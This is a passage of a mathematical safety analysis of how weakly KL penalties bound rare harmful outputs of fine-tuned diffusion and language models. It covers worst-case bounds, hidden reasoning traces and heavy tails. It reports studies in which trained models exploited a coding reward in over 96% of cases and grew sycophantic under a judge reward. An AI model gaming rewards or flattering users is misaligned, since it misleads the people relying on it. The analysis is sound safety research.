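where L_r and L_v limit how fast the reward and the original velocity can vary from point to point. For ε = 0.1 and both limits equal to 1, the average changes by at most 0.17. A harmful event is a yes-or-no property, which jumps from 0 to 1 at its boundary. No finite L_r covers that jump, so the result does not bound the event's probability.

In practice, the velocity penalty can still keep a model close to its reference. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on an aesthetic score, their method reached a reward of 8.24, compared with 6.87 for Adjoint Matching after the same number of updates. Its images were about as diverse as Adjoint Matching's and closer to the original model's.

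### Training with noise, deploying without it

Developers often fine-tune with a noisy sampler, which lets them compute a KL over whole sampling paths, and then switch the noise off for users. The path KL bounds the KL between the fine-tuned and reference models' final outputs under the noisy sampler, but not under the deployed one.

A small example shows how far apart they can be. Let s(x) be the network's score estimate, and consider two samplers that run for 10 units of time from X_0 ~ N(0, 1):

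- with noise, dX = (X + 2s(X)) dt + √2 dW
- without noise, dX = (X + s(X)) dt

For the reference, s(x) = −x, and both samplers output N(0, 1). If fine-tuning adds 0.5 to s everywhere, the drift with noise becomes −X + 1, which pulls the state toward 1. Without noise, the state moves at a constant speed of 0.5 and travels a distance of 5.

| Sampler | Fine-tuned output | Output KL (nats) | Path KL (nats) |
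|---|---|---|---|
| With noise | N(1, 1) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Without noise | N(5, 1) | 12.5 | infinite |

The deployed model's output KL is five times the path KL measured in training. The noise here is almost exactly memoryless, so the exact optimum for a linear reward would give nearly the same outputs with and without noise. A constant change to s is far from that optimum. The guarantee about switching noise levels applies to the optimum, but developers deploy whatever network training produces.

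Measured differences in average reward are much smaller. In *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an image generator on ImageReward, a model of human preferences. The average score rose from 0.32 to 0.92 when sampling with noise and to 0.84 when sampling without it. They also bound the difference in average reward under smoothness assumptions. But distributions with similar averages can still differ, as one of their one-dimensional examples shows, so we can infer little about rare outputs from these results.

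Even before fine-tuning, sampling with memoryless noise and sampling without noise can give different results in practice. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' base model scored 24.2 with memoryless noise and 28.3 without noise on a measure of how well images match their prompts. In theory the two distributions are identical, so the gap probably comes from using a finite number of steps. A path KL computed with noise therefore compares the fine-tuned model with a noticeably worse version of the reference than the one people use.

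### Language models and hidden reasoning

A language model also produces its output step by step, and the chain rule splits the KL of a whole reply into contributions from its tokens:

KL(q||p) = E_q[ Σ_i KL( q(·|x_{<i}) || p(·|x_{<i}) ) ],

where x_{<i} is the prompt and all tokens before position i. The sequence of tokens is both the path and the output, so there are no bridges to compare and the two KLs are equal. There is also no starting noise to cause a bias, because the prompt is given.

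Reasoning models are different if users see only the final answer. The hidden reasoning trace, z, then belongs to the path, and the answer, y, is its endpoint:

KL(q(z, y)||p(z, y)) = KL(q(y)||p(y)) + E_{y~q}[ KL( q(z|y) || p(z|y) ) ].

A KL penalty on all tokens still bounds the KL of the answers, but the measured value may mostly reflect changes in the reasoning trace. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question half the time. The KL of the answers then can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. But a fine-tuned model that reasons in a terser style might have a total KL of 10 nats and still answer "yes" half the time.

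As with diffusion, a bound on the total KL allows every answer distribution that an equal bound on the KL of the answers alone would allow. A model can change an answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of all the traces that lead to it by the same factor, in which case the total KL equals the KL of the answers.

Penalizing only the answer's tokens would not bound the KL between the two models' answer distributions. Suppose one in a million of the reference's traces leads to a harmful answer, which the reference always gives after those traces and never gives otherwise. A fine-tuned model that writes only those traces, and then answers as the reference would, gives the harmful answer every time. The penalty is zero because both models give the answer tokens the same probabilities after the same trace, but the KL between their answer distributions is ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8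 nats.

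## How likely can a rare harmful output become within a KL budget?

Suppose the reference model p gives a certain kind of harmful reply once in a million times, and the developers know only that the fine-tuned model q satisfies KL(q||p) ≤ κ. The highest rate at which q can give that kind of reply has an exact formula. For κ = 1 nat, this maximum is 9.5%.

### The exact bound

Let A be the harmful event, with probability ε under the reference and δ under the fine-tuned model, and let B be everything outside A. The chain rule splits the KL into a part for the yes-or-no question of whether the output is in A, and two parts for what happens inside each set:

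KL(q||p) = d(δ||ε) + δ·KL(q_A||p_A) + (1 − δ)·KL(q_B||p_B),

where q_A is the distribution of the fine-tuned model's outputs given that they fall in A (and likewise for the others), and

d(δ||ε) = δ ln(δ/ε) + (1 − δ) ln( (1 − δ)/(1 − ε) ).

*ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, uses the same split. The last two terms cannot be negative, which gives the binary KL bound d(δ||ε) ≤ κ.

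A simpler version follows by expanding the logarithms. The terms that don't involve ε add up to minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ, which is at most ln 2. Dropping one small positive term leaves

δ ≤ (κ + ln 2) / ln(1/ε).

This bound depends on the reference probability only through its logarithm. If the harmful output is a thousand times less likely under the reference model, with probability 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁶, the bound falls by only a third.

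The binary bound cannot be improved. Multiplying the reference probability of every output in A by δ/ε, and of every other output by (1 − δ)/(1 − ε), leaves the proportions within A and within B unchanged. The last two terms of the split are then zero, and the KL is exactly d(δ||ε). Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, prove this for a broad class of divergences. They replace any fine-tuned model's density ratio with its average inside A and its average outside A, which preserves the probability of A and does not increase the divergence. The worst case therefore depends only on ε and κ.

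The same inequality applies to beneficial outputs. *Mining or Synthesis* (2026) uses it to calculate how far a model must move from its reference to make a rare correct solution common. If a KL budget lets a model learn to solve a problem it used to get right once in a thousand tries, it also permits the same rise in a harmful output that used to occur once in a thousand replies.

### The worst cases

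Solving d(δ||ε) = κ numerically gives the largest possible probability of the harmful event:

| Reference probability ε | κ = 0.01 | κ = 0.1 | κ = 1 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.82% | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.16% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.079% | 0.68% | 5.9% | 52% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.052% | 0.47% | 4.3% | 39% |

In a million replies, a harmful output with ε = 10⁻⁶ would occur about once under the reference and up to 95,000 times (9.5%) under a model 1 nat away. The simpler formula gives 12% for that case, which is close, but at 0.1 nats it gives 5.7% instead of 1.2%. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that the worst case approaches κ/ln(1/ε) as ε approaches zero with κ fixed, and that the stronger divergences they study allow far less amplification of rare events.

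The entry of 100% means that the budget no longer limits the event's probability. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, note that conditioning a distribution on A, so that A always happens, gives a KL of exactly ln(1/ε) from the original. That is 6.9 nats for a one-in-a-thousand event and 13.8 nats for one in a million. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) find the same threshold in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, where an adversary may alter an agent's environment within a KL budget. Once the budget reaches ln(1/p), where p is the smallest positive transition probability, the adversary can send the agent to the worst reachable state every time.

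Smaller increases require very little KL. Raising the probability of a harmful output tenfold, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, takes 1.4×10⁻⁵ nats. For a rare event with probability ε under the reference model, a k-fold rise takes about ε(k ln k − k + 1) nats, so a budget must be below about 14ε to rule out a tenfold rise. Eliminating the harmful output takes even less, about ε nats. The total KL of a fine-tuned model is therefore almost no help in determining how the probabilities of its rare outputs changed.

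For chatbots, κ is usually an average over prompts. The binary bound still holds for the average harm rate over the same prompts, because d is convex, but it does not cap the rate on any particular prompt. If a prompt appears a thousandth of the time and the average KL is 0.1 nats, the KL on that prompt could be as high as 100 nats.

### The worst one-nat sampler

In the one-dimensional diffusion example, the reference output X_1 follows N(0, 1). Let the harmful event be X_1 > 5, which has a reference probability of 2.9×10⁻⁷. The constant control of √2 has a path KL of 1 nat and raises this probability almost 600-fold, to 1.7×10⁻⁴. The worst sampler with the same path KL raises it to 8.6%, about 500 times the probability under the constant control.

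An indicator reward, equal to 1 for outputs in A and 0 for all others, produces this sampler. The tilted distribution for this reward multiplies the density inside A by exp(1/β) relative to the density outside, which is the two-valued change that attains the bound. To reach a probability of δ, the factor must be

exp(1/β) = [δ/(1 − δ)]·[(1 − ε)/ε].

For δ = 8.6%, this is about 327,000, so β is 0.079.

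The control follows from the formula derived earlier, u* = σ²∇ log E_P[exp(r/β)], with σ = 1. From state x at time t, the reference adds noise with variance 1 − t, so it ends above 5 with probability

π(t, x) = Φ( (x − 5)/√(1 − t) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1). The expected value of exp(r/β) is 1 + (exp(1/β) − 1)·π, and the gradient of its logarithm is

u*(t, x) = (exp(1/β) − 1)·(∂π/∂x) / ( 1 + (exp(1/β) − 1)·π ).

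| Time | State | Worst-case control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.000003 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.3 |

The control pushes every path slightly upward at the start. On a path that stays near zero, this push soon fades. If a path happens to be halfway to 5 at time ½, the control is about 5.3, which is strong enough to take it the rest of the way.

About 91% of the paths end below 5, and they have the same distribution as the reference's own paths that end there, because the optimal control preserves bridges. The other 8.6% each have a log density ratio of 12.6, but they are few enough that the average over all paths is only 1 nat. The constant control instead shifts every output by a moderate amount, which anyone comparing samples from the two models would soon notice.

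### Why Pinsker's inequality gives so little

Pinsker's inequality is a common way to turn a KL divergence into a statement about probabilities:

|δ − ε| ≤ √(κ/2).

With a KL budget of 1 nat, Pinsker's inequality allows any event's probability to rise by up to 71 percentage points. Above 2 nats, the bound exceeds 100 points and rules nothing out. At 0.1 nats it allows a rise of 22 points, but an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model can actually reach at most 1.2%.

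The derivation of Pinsker's inequality in *ThinkSafe* shows why the bound is loose for rare events. As a function of u, d(u||ε) has second derivative 1/(u(1 − u)). The proof replaces this with its minimum, 4, which occurs at u = ½, but at u = 10⁻⁶ the true value is about a million. As a result, the increase over ε that the bound allows doesn't depend on ε. To guarantee that a harm with ε = 10⁻⁶ stays below 10⁻⁵, Pinsker's inequality requires a KL budget of 1.6×10⁻¹⁰ nats, although 1.4×10⁻⁵ nats is enough.

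In an earlier paper, *Path-Space Information Bounds for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis of Stochastic Dynamics*, Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2015) contrast Pinsker-type bounds with tighter ones that take account of the quantity being bounded. For a yes-or-no event, their bound becomes

δ ≤ min over c > 0 of [ κ + ln(1 + ε(eᶜ − 1)) ] / c.

This is the binary KL bound in another form. The best c is the value of 1/β in the worst-case control.

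Pinsker's inequality is much tighter when the event is common. If 20% of the reference's replies are unsafe and the KL is 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality caps the new rate at 30%, while the exact limit is 28.4%. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies the inequality to similarly common unsafe replies and points out that a KL measured on one set of prompts, in one context, bounds the change in the unsafe rate only for those prompts in that context. The binary bound has the same restriction. The paper's training penalty used a different context from plain chat, so its small logged KL values do not limit how unsafe the model becomes in plain chat.

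### Do impossible outputs stay impossible?

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) defend KL in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* by arguing that a bad outcome that is impossible under the reference remains impossible under any model with a finite KL from the reference. They contrast this with total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two models give to any event. A limit of 0.1 on total variation would let a fine-tuned model give a 10% probability to an outcome that is impossible under the reference.

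A finite KL budget rules out any output that has zero probability under the reference model, because giving such an output any positive probability makes the divergence infinite. This can also rule out outputs that developers want. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that when the reference has zero probability of solving a problem, so does the optimum of a KL-penalized objective, whatever the reward for success.

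But generative models make very few outputs impossible. A language model's last layer, the softmax, exponentiates scores to get token probabilities, and the exponential of a finite score is never zero, so every sequence of tokens up to the length limit has positive probability. Noisy diffusion samplers typically don't rule out any outputs either.

An output that is extremely unlikely under the reference can become far more likely within a small KL budget. In the one-dimensional example, the reference produces an output above 20 with probability 3×10⁻⁸⁹, so no one would ever see it happen. The worst-case distribution within 1 nat of the reference produces such outputs 0.5% of the time. Developers can make the probability of some outputs exactly zero by blocking certain tokens during sampling, but that guarantee comes from the block and would hold without any KL penalty.

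### Do unlikely outputs stay unlikely?

Cohen and colleagues also make the stronger claim that when very bad outcomes are unlikely under the reference, KL regularization "ensures they remain very unlikely". They say this to explain the method's appeal, before showing how it can fail when the reference only imitates a trusted policy. But even with a perfectly trustworthy reference, the claim holds only for small KL budgets.

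If "very unlikely" means at most one in a thousand, the largest budget that guarantees it is d(0.001||ε), which is 0.006 nats for ε = 10⁻⁶, 0.013 nats for ε = 10⁻⁹ and 0.020 nats for ε = 10⁻¹². With a budget of 1 nat, the reference probability ε would have to be below about 10⁻⁴³⁸. A single 500-token reply can easily be that improbable, but a harmful event usually includes an enormous number of replies, and ε is the sum of their probabilities.

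This kind of conversion is well known in operations research. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Hu and Hong showed in 2013 that limiting an event's probability under every distribution in a KL ball is equivalent to setting a stricter limit under the distribution at its center. For safety, the stricter limit is too low to check by sampling from the reference.

In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues gave a language model KL budgets of 10 and 20 nats per conversation. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make any behavior certain if the reference model produces it at least once in 22,000 conversations. With 20 nats, once in 485 million is enough. They advise developers to consider the total KL rather than the KL per token, and the binary bound supports this advice. Even an average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 500-token reply.

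The KL penalty on a single token grows only logarithmically as the reference model's probability for that token shrinks, though *CARE-RFT* criticizes this penalty for blocking exploration. Raising a token's probability from one in a million to 1% produces a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Making the token certain produces 13.8 nats, which is a penalty of 0.55 units of reward when β = 0.04 and 0.014 units when β = 0.001. If correct answers earn a reward of 1, neither penalty is large enough to rule out the change.

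### What training tends to produce

A KL budget permits these worst cases, but training would reach them only if it rewarded the harm and nothing else, which ordinary rewards do not do. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) restates the known result that, at the exact optimum of the penalized objective, two replies to a prompt that earn the same reward have the same odds relative to each other as under the reference. Training to the optimum therefore does not favor a harmful reply over a harmless one unless the reward does. *SAGE* (2026) makes the related point that a rare reply's probability grows only in proportion to its probability under the reference, while the total probability increasingly concentrates on replies that were already common.

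Measurements on language models fit this picture. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards by sampling many answers to each benchmark question and checking whether any was correct. Overall, more questions lost their correct answers than gained one, so rare solutions disappeared more often than they emerged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect gradual change: each update on the model's own samples tends to keep it close in KL to its previous version. The distance after thousands of updates could still be large. Both papers study correct answers, but it is plausible to extrapolate that harmful outputs that don't affect the reward would also tend to become rarer.

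When the reward does favor bad behavior, training can make it almost universal. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) first trained a model on human examples, then rewarded correct answers while penalizing KL from the first stage. On a coding task based on the number puzzle Countdown, the model exploited the reward in over 96% of cases, and no version of the KL penalty tested prevented it. The paper attributes this to KL constraining individual tokens, while cheating is a property of the whole reply. That can't be a complete explanation, because the token KLs add up to the KL of the whole reply. The binary bound suggests a simpler one, that frequent cheating may require little KL. If the model cheated in 1% of replies after the first stage, it could cheat in 96% with a KL of as little as 4.3 nats.

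The KL penalty does little to discourage removing rare harms that developers have already identified. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) argues that if the reference produces bad outputs with positive probability, so does the optimum of the penalized objective, and any model that produces fewer of them must score lower. Removing a harm of probability δ from the optimum and rescaling the rest proportionally lowers the objective by −β ln(1 − δ), or about βδ when δ is small. With β = 0.05 and a one-in-a-million harm, the loss is 5×10⁻⁸ units of reward.

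## What happens to averages and to the tails of a distribution?

A KL budget limits how far fine-tuning can move the average of a numerical property of the output, such as its reward, its length or the damage from an agent's mistake. This holds only if very large values are rare enough under the reference. Otherwise, even a tiny budget lets the average grow without limit.

### The bound on averages

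Let g(x) be a numerical score of an output. If KL(q||p) ≤ κ, then for every λ > 0

E_q[g] ≤ ( κ + ln E_p[exp(λg)] ) / λ.

This is the Donsker–Varadhan bound. Dupuis and colleagues prove it by comparing q with the tilted distribution R(x) = p(x)·exp(λg(x))/E_p[exp(λg)]. Writing out the logarithms gives

KL(q||R) = KL(q||p) − λ·E_q[g] + ln E_p[exp(λg)].

The left side cannot be negative, so rearranging gives the bound. The bound is an equality when q = R and KL(R||p) = κ. Therefore, the model that raises the average of g the most within a KL budget is the optimum of the penalized objective with g as the reward and β = 1/λ.

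The expectation E_p[exp(λg)] is an exponential moment of g. For many scores it grows no faster than it would for a normal distribution. A score is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

ln E_p[exp(λ(g − E_p[g]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ.

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ gives equality. For any sub-Gaussian score, the Donsker–Varadhan bound becomes

E_q[g] − E_p[g] ≤ κ/λ + λσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at λ = √(2κ)/σ, where it equals σ√(2κ). Applying the same argument to −g gives the same limit on a decrease.

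In the one-dimensional diffusion example, the reference output follows N(0, 1), so a KL of at most 1 nat limits the shift in the mean to √2. A constant control of √2 has a path KL of 1 nat and shifts the mean by exactly this amount.

With a KL budget of 0.01 nats, the average can move by at most 0.14σ, but a one-in-a-million event can become 1,600 times likelier. Small budgets therefore limit changes in averages much better than changes in the probability of rare events. At 10 nats, the average can move by up to 4.5σ, which is a large shift for most scores.

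Any bounded score is sub-Gaussian, with σ at most half its range. For a yes-or-no score, this gives Pinsker's inequality. Half the range is often a larger value for σ than necessary. Dupuis and colleagues show that for small budgets, the score's standard deviation under the reference can replace it, up to an error proportional to κ. If ratings run from 1 to 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the limit at 0.01 nats falls from 0.64 to about 0.14.

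The bound also extends to averages over long paths. The KL of a path grows with its length, but an average over more steps fluctuates less, and the two effects cancel. For example, suppose a reply has n independent tokens, each with a score that is sub-Gaussian with parameter s, and fine-tuning adds k nats of KL per token. The average score then has σ = s/√n and the total KL is nk, so the expected average can shift by at most s√(2k), regardless of the reply's length. The KL per token can therefore be the relevant number for averages over a long reply, but the total KL is the relevant number for rare events.

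### How much reward can a language model gain?

Experiments on language models have often found that the gain in the reward being optimized grows roughly like the square root of the KL. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives this curve as an upper limit. If the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference model, the average gain is at most

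σ·√( 2·KL(q||p) ).

Mroueh and Nitsure state the same condition in a later version of the paper. The limit depends on the reward's distribution under the reference model, not on the training method, so a better algorithm cannot exceed it.

This limit also applies to best-of-n sampling, in which the reference model generates n replies and the one with the highest reward is kept. Under mild assumptions, Mroueh proves that the KL of this procedure is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16 that is 1.84 nats, which limits the gain to 1.92σ. If the rewards are normally distributed, the best of 16 replies scores on average 1.77σ above the mean, which is close to the limit.

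Rewards with heavier tails allow larger gains. For sub-gamma rewards, whose tails lie between those of normal and exponential distributions, Mroueh adds a term c·KL to the limit, where c measures how heavy the tail is. Suppose one reward is normal and another is exponential, both with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. With a KL divergence of 10 nats, the average can rise to 5.5 for the normal reward and 13.6 for the exponential one.

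If the reward is also sub-Gaussian under the fine-tuned model, with parameter σ_q, then the gain is also at most σ_q√(2 KL(p||q)), where KL(p||q) is the forward KL. The gain is then at most the smaller of the two limits.

### When no budget limits the average

For some scores, E_p[exp(λg)] is infinite for every λ > 0. The Donsker–Varadhan bound is then infinite, and so is any other bound based on KL alone.

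Suppose a score has a Pareto distribution, a standard model of quantities with occasional huge values, and exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for every x above 1. Its mean is 1.5, and it exceeds one million with probability 10⁻¹⁸. By the binary KL bound, a divergence of 0.01 nats is enough to raise that probability to 0.031%, which makes the mean at least 310. The same divergence could instead raise the probability of exceeding one billion to 0.019%, which makes the mean at least 190,000. Higher thresholds always give higher means, because the allowed probability falls more slowly than the threshold rises.

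A KL limit of κ also fails to bound the mean of any score without an exponential moment. If the score exceeds t with a small probability ε under the reference, the binary KL bound allows the fine-tuned model to exceed t with probability about κ/ln(1/ε), which adds about κt/ln(1/ε) to the mean. This increase can be arbitrarily large if the tail is heavier than exponential. With such a score as the reward, the penalized objective has no maximum for any β.

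How quickly the mean can grow depends on the tail. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tails of the form exp(−x^θ), which are heavier than exponential when θ is below 1 but lighter than any Pareto tail. In an example adapted from the paper, a model returns the highest-scoring of n reference outputs with probability 0.1/ln n, and otherwise returns a single reference output. Its KL divergence from the reference stays below 0.1 nats for every n. For θ = ½, the mean score is 2 under the reference, 3.5 for n = one million and 4.9 for n = one trillion. The mean grows without limit as n increases, but reaching 10 would take an n of about 10³⁴.

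### Heavy tails in every KL neighborhood

The tail of a distribution is the probability that a quantity exceeds x, for large x. Engineers and insurers need to estimate tails beyond anything in their records, for example to prepare for a storm that occurs once in a thousand years. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis*, asked how wrong such an estimate could be if the true distribution lies within some divergence of the fitted one. They report that every KL neighborhood, however small, contains a distribution whose tail is at least

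c / ln²( u(x) )

for all large x, where u(x) is the reference tail and c is a positive constant.

Their construction starts with a very heavy-tailed distribution at a finite KL from the reference, then mixes a little of it into the reference. A convenient choice has the density ratio

2 / ( u·(1 − ln u)³ ).

Integrating this ratio gives a tail of 1/(1 − ln u)², and the KL from the reference is ln 2 − ½, or 0.193 nats. Because KL is convex, a mixture with a fraction a of this distribution and 1 − a of the reference has a KL of at most 0.193a. Any positive budget therefore allows some positive a. For 0.01 nats, a can be 5.2%. (Blanchet and Murthy's detailed proposition for Pareto-like references has a cube instead of a square, but only because its proof bounds the tail loosely.)

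The table applies this mixture to an exponential reference with tail e⁻ˣ and to the Pareto reference with tail x⁻³. For comparison, the last column repeats the binary KL bound's worst cases for 0.01 nats.

| Threshold, exponential | Threshold, Pareto | Reference tail | Tail of the mixture | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 10 | 10⁻³ | 0.18% | 0.82% |
| 13.8 | 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.024% | 0.16% |
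| 20.7 | 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.011% | 0.079% |
| 27.6 | 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.0063% | 0.052% |

A different distribution attains the largest possible value at each threshold. The mixture is a single distribution, but its value is within a factor of about ten of the largest possible at every threshold shown.

For the exponential reference, the mixture has a tail that falls like a/x². Its mean is still exactly 1, but its variance is infinite. This is consistent with the Donsker–Varadhan bound, because x has an exponential moment under this reference and x² does not. For the Pareto reference, the tail falls like a/(9 ln² x), so slowly that even the mean is infinite.

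The mixture also gives the running diffusion example a heavy tail. The reference N(0, 1) produces an output above 10 with probability 8×10⁻²⁴. The mixture, which is 0.01 nats from the reference, does so with probability 1.8×10⁻⁵ and has an infinite fourth moment. A sampler that keeps the reference's bridges can produce this mixture with a path KL of at most 0.01 nats.

Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, calculate the largest possible tail at each threshold. For a reference whose tail falls like x⁻ᵇ, the limit under a KL budget is approximately

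κ / (b·ln x).

They also find the same logarithmic tail when the budget limits the sum of the forward and reverse KL. When the budget instead limits the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded divergence related to KL, the worst case does not fall to zero, however high the threshold.

### Rényi divergences

KL allows such heavy tails because it averages only the logarithm of the density ratio. Rényi divergences average a power of the ratio instead. For an order a above 1,

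D_a(q||p) = 1/(a − 1) · ln E_q[ (q(x)/p(x))^{a−1} ].

As a approaches 1, the Rényi divergence D_a approaches KL(q||p). D_a never decreases as a grows, and as a goes to infinity it approaches the max-divergence D_∞, the log of the largest density ratio. In the earlier example with three possible replies, where the ratios were 0.67, 3.33 and 10, the KL is 0.35 nats, D₂ is 0.88 and D_∞ is 2.3.

Blanchet and Murthy find that for any order a above 1, the worst-case tail falls roughly like the reference tail raised to the power (a − 1)/a. With a = 2, an exponential tail e⁻ˣ can become e^{−x/2}, which is still light, and a Pareto tail x⁻³ can become x^{−1.5}. The size of the budget affects only the constant factor. Birghila and colleagues obtain the same exponents. As a approaches 1, the power approaches zero, which is consistent with the logarithmic tails that KL allows.

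An order above 1 doesn't preserve every property of the reference. For example, a Pareto reference with tail x⁻³ has finite variance, but its neighborhood can include a distribution with tail x^{−1.5}, which has infinite variance. For this reference, the order must be above 3 to keep the variance finite throughout the neighborhood.

Blanchet and Murthy tried the method on 48 years of rainfall records from south-west England. Under the fitted model, the daily rainfall that occurs once in a hundred years was 99 mm. Allowing for every distribution within 0.05 nats of that model in D₂ raised the estimate by a usable safety margin, to 132 mm.

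Rényi budgets also limit averages under weaker conditions. For order 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|E_q[g] − E_p[g]| ≤ s·√( exp(D₂(q||p)) − 1 ),

where s is the standard deviation of g under the reference. A finite variance is enough. For the Pareto score, s is 0.87, so a D₂ of 0.01 nats limits the change in the mean to 0.09, whereas a KL of 0.01 nats sets no upper limit. This bound grows exponentially, however, and at 10 nats it allows a shift of 148 standard deviations. When the reward's tail is no heavier than exp(−x^θ), Zhang and colleagues prove a limit for every order above 1 that grows only like the budget to the power 1/θ.

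### Tails of pictures and text

Pixels have a limited range, and a reply has a limited length and a finite vocabulary, so a score that is finite for every output has a maximum, and all its exponential moments are finite. A limit on KL divergence therefore always bounds the score's average, but the bound can be too loose to be useful. If the Pareto score above has a maximum of one million, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats still allows its mean to rise from 1.5 to 310.

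For generative models, then, the relevant tail is that of a score, such as reward, toxicity or damage, over the range of values that outputs can reach. A toxicity classifier that reports a probability between 0 and 1 can't produce extreme values, and a KL divergence of 0.01 nats can raise its average by at most 7 percentage points. The damage from the same outputs may have a much heavier tail. An agent's typical mistake might waste a few minutes, while a deleted database could cost a company millions of dollars.

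Reward models usually have no maximum score because, as Mroueh notes, their last layer is typically linear. According to Zhang and colleagues, widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, which makes the square-root limit plausible there, though heavy tails can appear once training exploits a reward model's errors. Sampling from the reference model cannot show whether the tails are heavy, because a million samples give little information about events rarer than one in a million. In the Pareto example, the rise in the mean came from outputs with a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

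## Is the exact optimum of the penalized objective safer than the worst case?

The worst case under a KL budget is the most harmful model the budget allows. Training with a KL penalty instead aims at one model, the tilted distribution q*. If the reward has a limited range, q* can multiply the reference's probability for any output by at most a fixed factor. A KL budget alone doesn't guarantee such a limit. At the penalty weights developers often use, however, that factor can be enormous.

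### Deriving the optimum

Let Z = E_p[exp(r/β)], so that q*(x) = p(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β ln( q*(x)/p(x) ) + β ln Z.

Substituting this into the penalized objective gives, for any model q,

E_q[r] − β·KL(q||p) = β ln Z − β·KL(q||q*).

The first term on the right is the same for every q. The second is zero when q = q* and negative otherwise, so q* is the only optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this short proof. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that the proof needs no calculus, only the fact that KL divergences are never negative.

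In the earlier example with three replies, the rewards were 0, 1 and 2, and the reference gave the flattering reply 1% of the time. The optimum q* gives that reply 6.1% of the time at β = 1, 26% at β = 0.5 and 99.96% at β = 0.1.

### How the optimum changes a harm

Adding up q*(x) over the outputs in a harmful event A gives

q*(A)/p(A) = E_p[ exp(r/β) | A ] / E_p[ exp(r/β) ].

The harm becomes rarer if its average exponentiated reward is below the overall average, and more common if it is above. The exponential gives the highest-scoring harmful outputs the most weight. Suppose β = 0.1, every harmless reply has a reward of 0.5, and 99% of harmful replies have a reward of 0 while the other 1% have a reward of 1. The harmful replies have an average reward of only 0.01, but if they are rare to begin with, they still become about 1.5 times as likely.

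Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, calculated q* exactly for a real language model. They asked Qwen3.8-27B trivia questions after the user had said they believed a wrong answer, and allowed only two replies, the correct answer and the user's. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time. With a reward from a judge that favored agreeing with the user, and β = 0.25, q* was wrong 37.7% of the time. The researchers calculated q* from its formula without training a model, so a training failure can't explain the increase. At the same β, a reward of 0 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones would have divided the odds of a wrong answer by e⁴, or about 55.

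### A cap on every density ratio

Suppose the rewards for a prompt all lie within a range of width R. The density ratio q*(x)/p(x) is exp(r(x)/β)/Z. The numerator is at most exp(R/β) times its smallest possible value, and Z is at least that smallest value, so

q*(x)/p(x) ≤ exp(R/β).

The max-divergence of q* from p is at most R/β. This bound holds for every output and every prompt, whereas a KL budget limits only an average. It also means that the probability of a score exceeding any given threshold is at most exp(R/β) times as high under q* as under p, so a Pareto tail x⁻³ cannot turn into one of the logarithmic tails that a KL budget allows.

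For R = 1 and β = 0.1 the cap is 22,026, and a harm with a reference probability of 10⁻⁶ can reach about 2.2%. The same calculation for other weights gives:

| β | Largest density ratio | Harm with ε = 10⁻⁶ | Harm with ε = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7×10⁻⁶ | 2.7×10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 0.0022% |
| 0.05 | 4.9×10⁸ | 99.8% | 33% |
| 0.04 | 7.2×10¹⁰ | 99.999% | 98.6% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³⁴ | 100% | 100% |

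A harm reaches these values if it earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. In that case q* is also the worst case for its own KL, which is 0.19 nats at β = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁶. The optimum is therefore no safer than other models at the same KL if the reward singles out the harm. It is safer because the reward can only pay for so much KL. The earlier limit on the KL, the gain in reward divided by β, exceeds the actual KL of q* by exactly the forward KL:

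( E_{q*}[r] − E_p[r] )/β = KL(q*||p) + KL(p||q*).

If developers know only that β = 0.1 and that the gain is at most 1, the KL is at most 10 nats, and the binary KL bound allows the probability of the one-in-a-million harm to rise to 76%. Using the form of q* lowers this limit to 2.2%.

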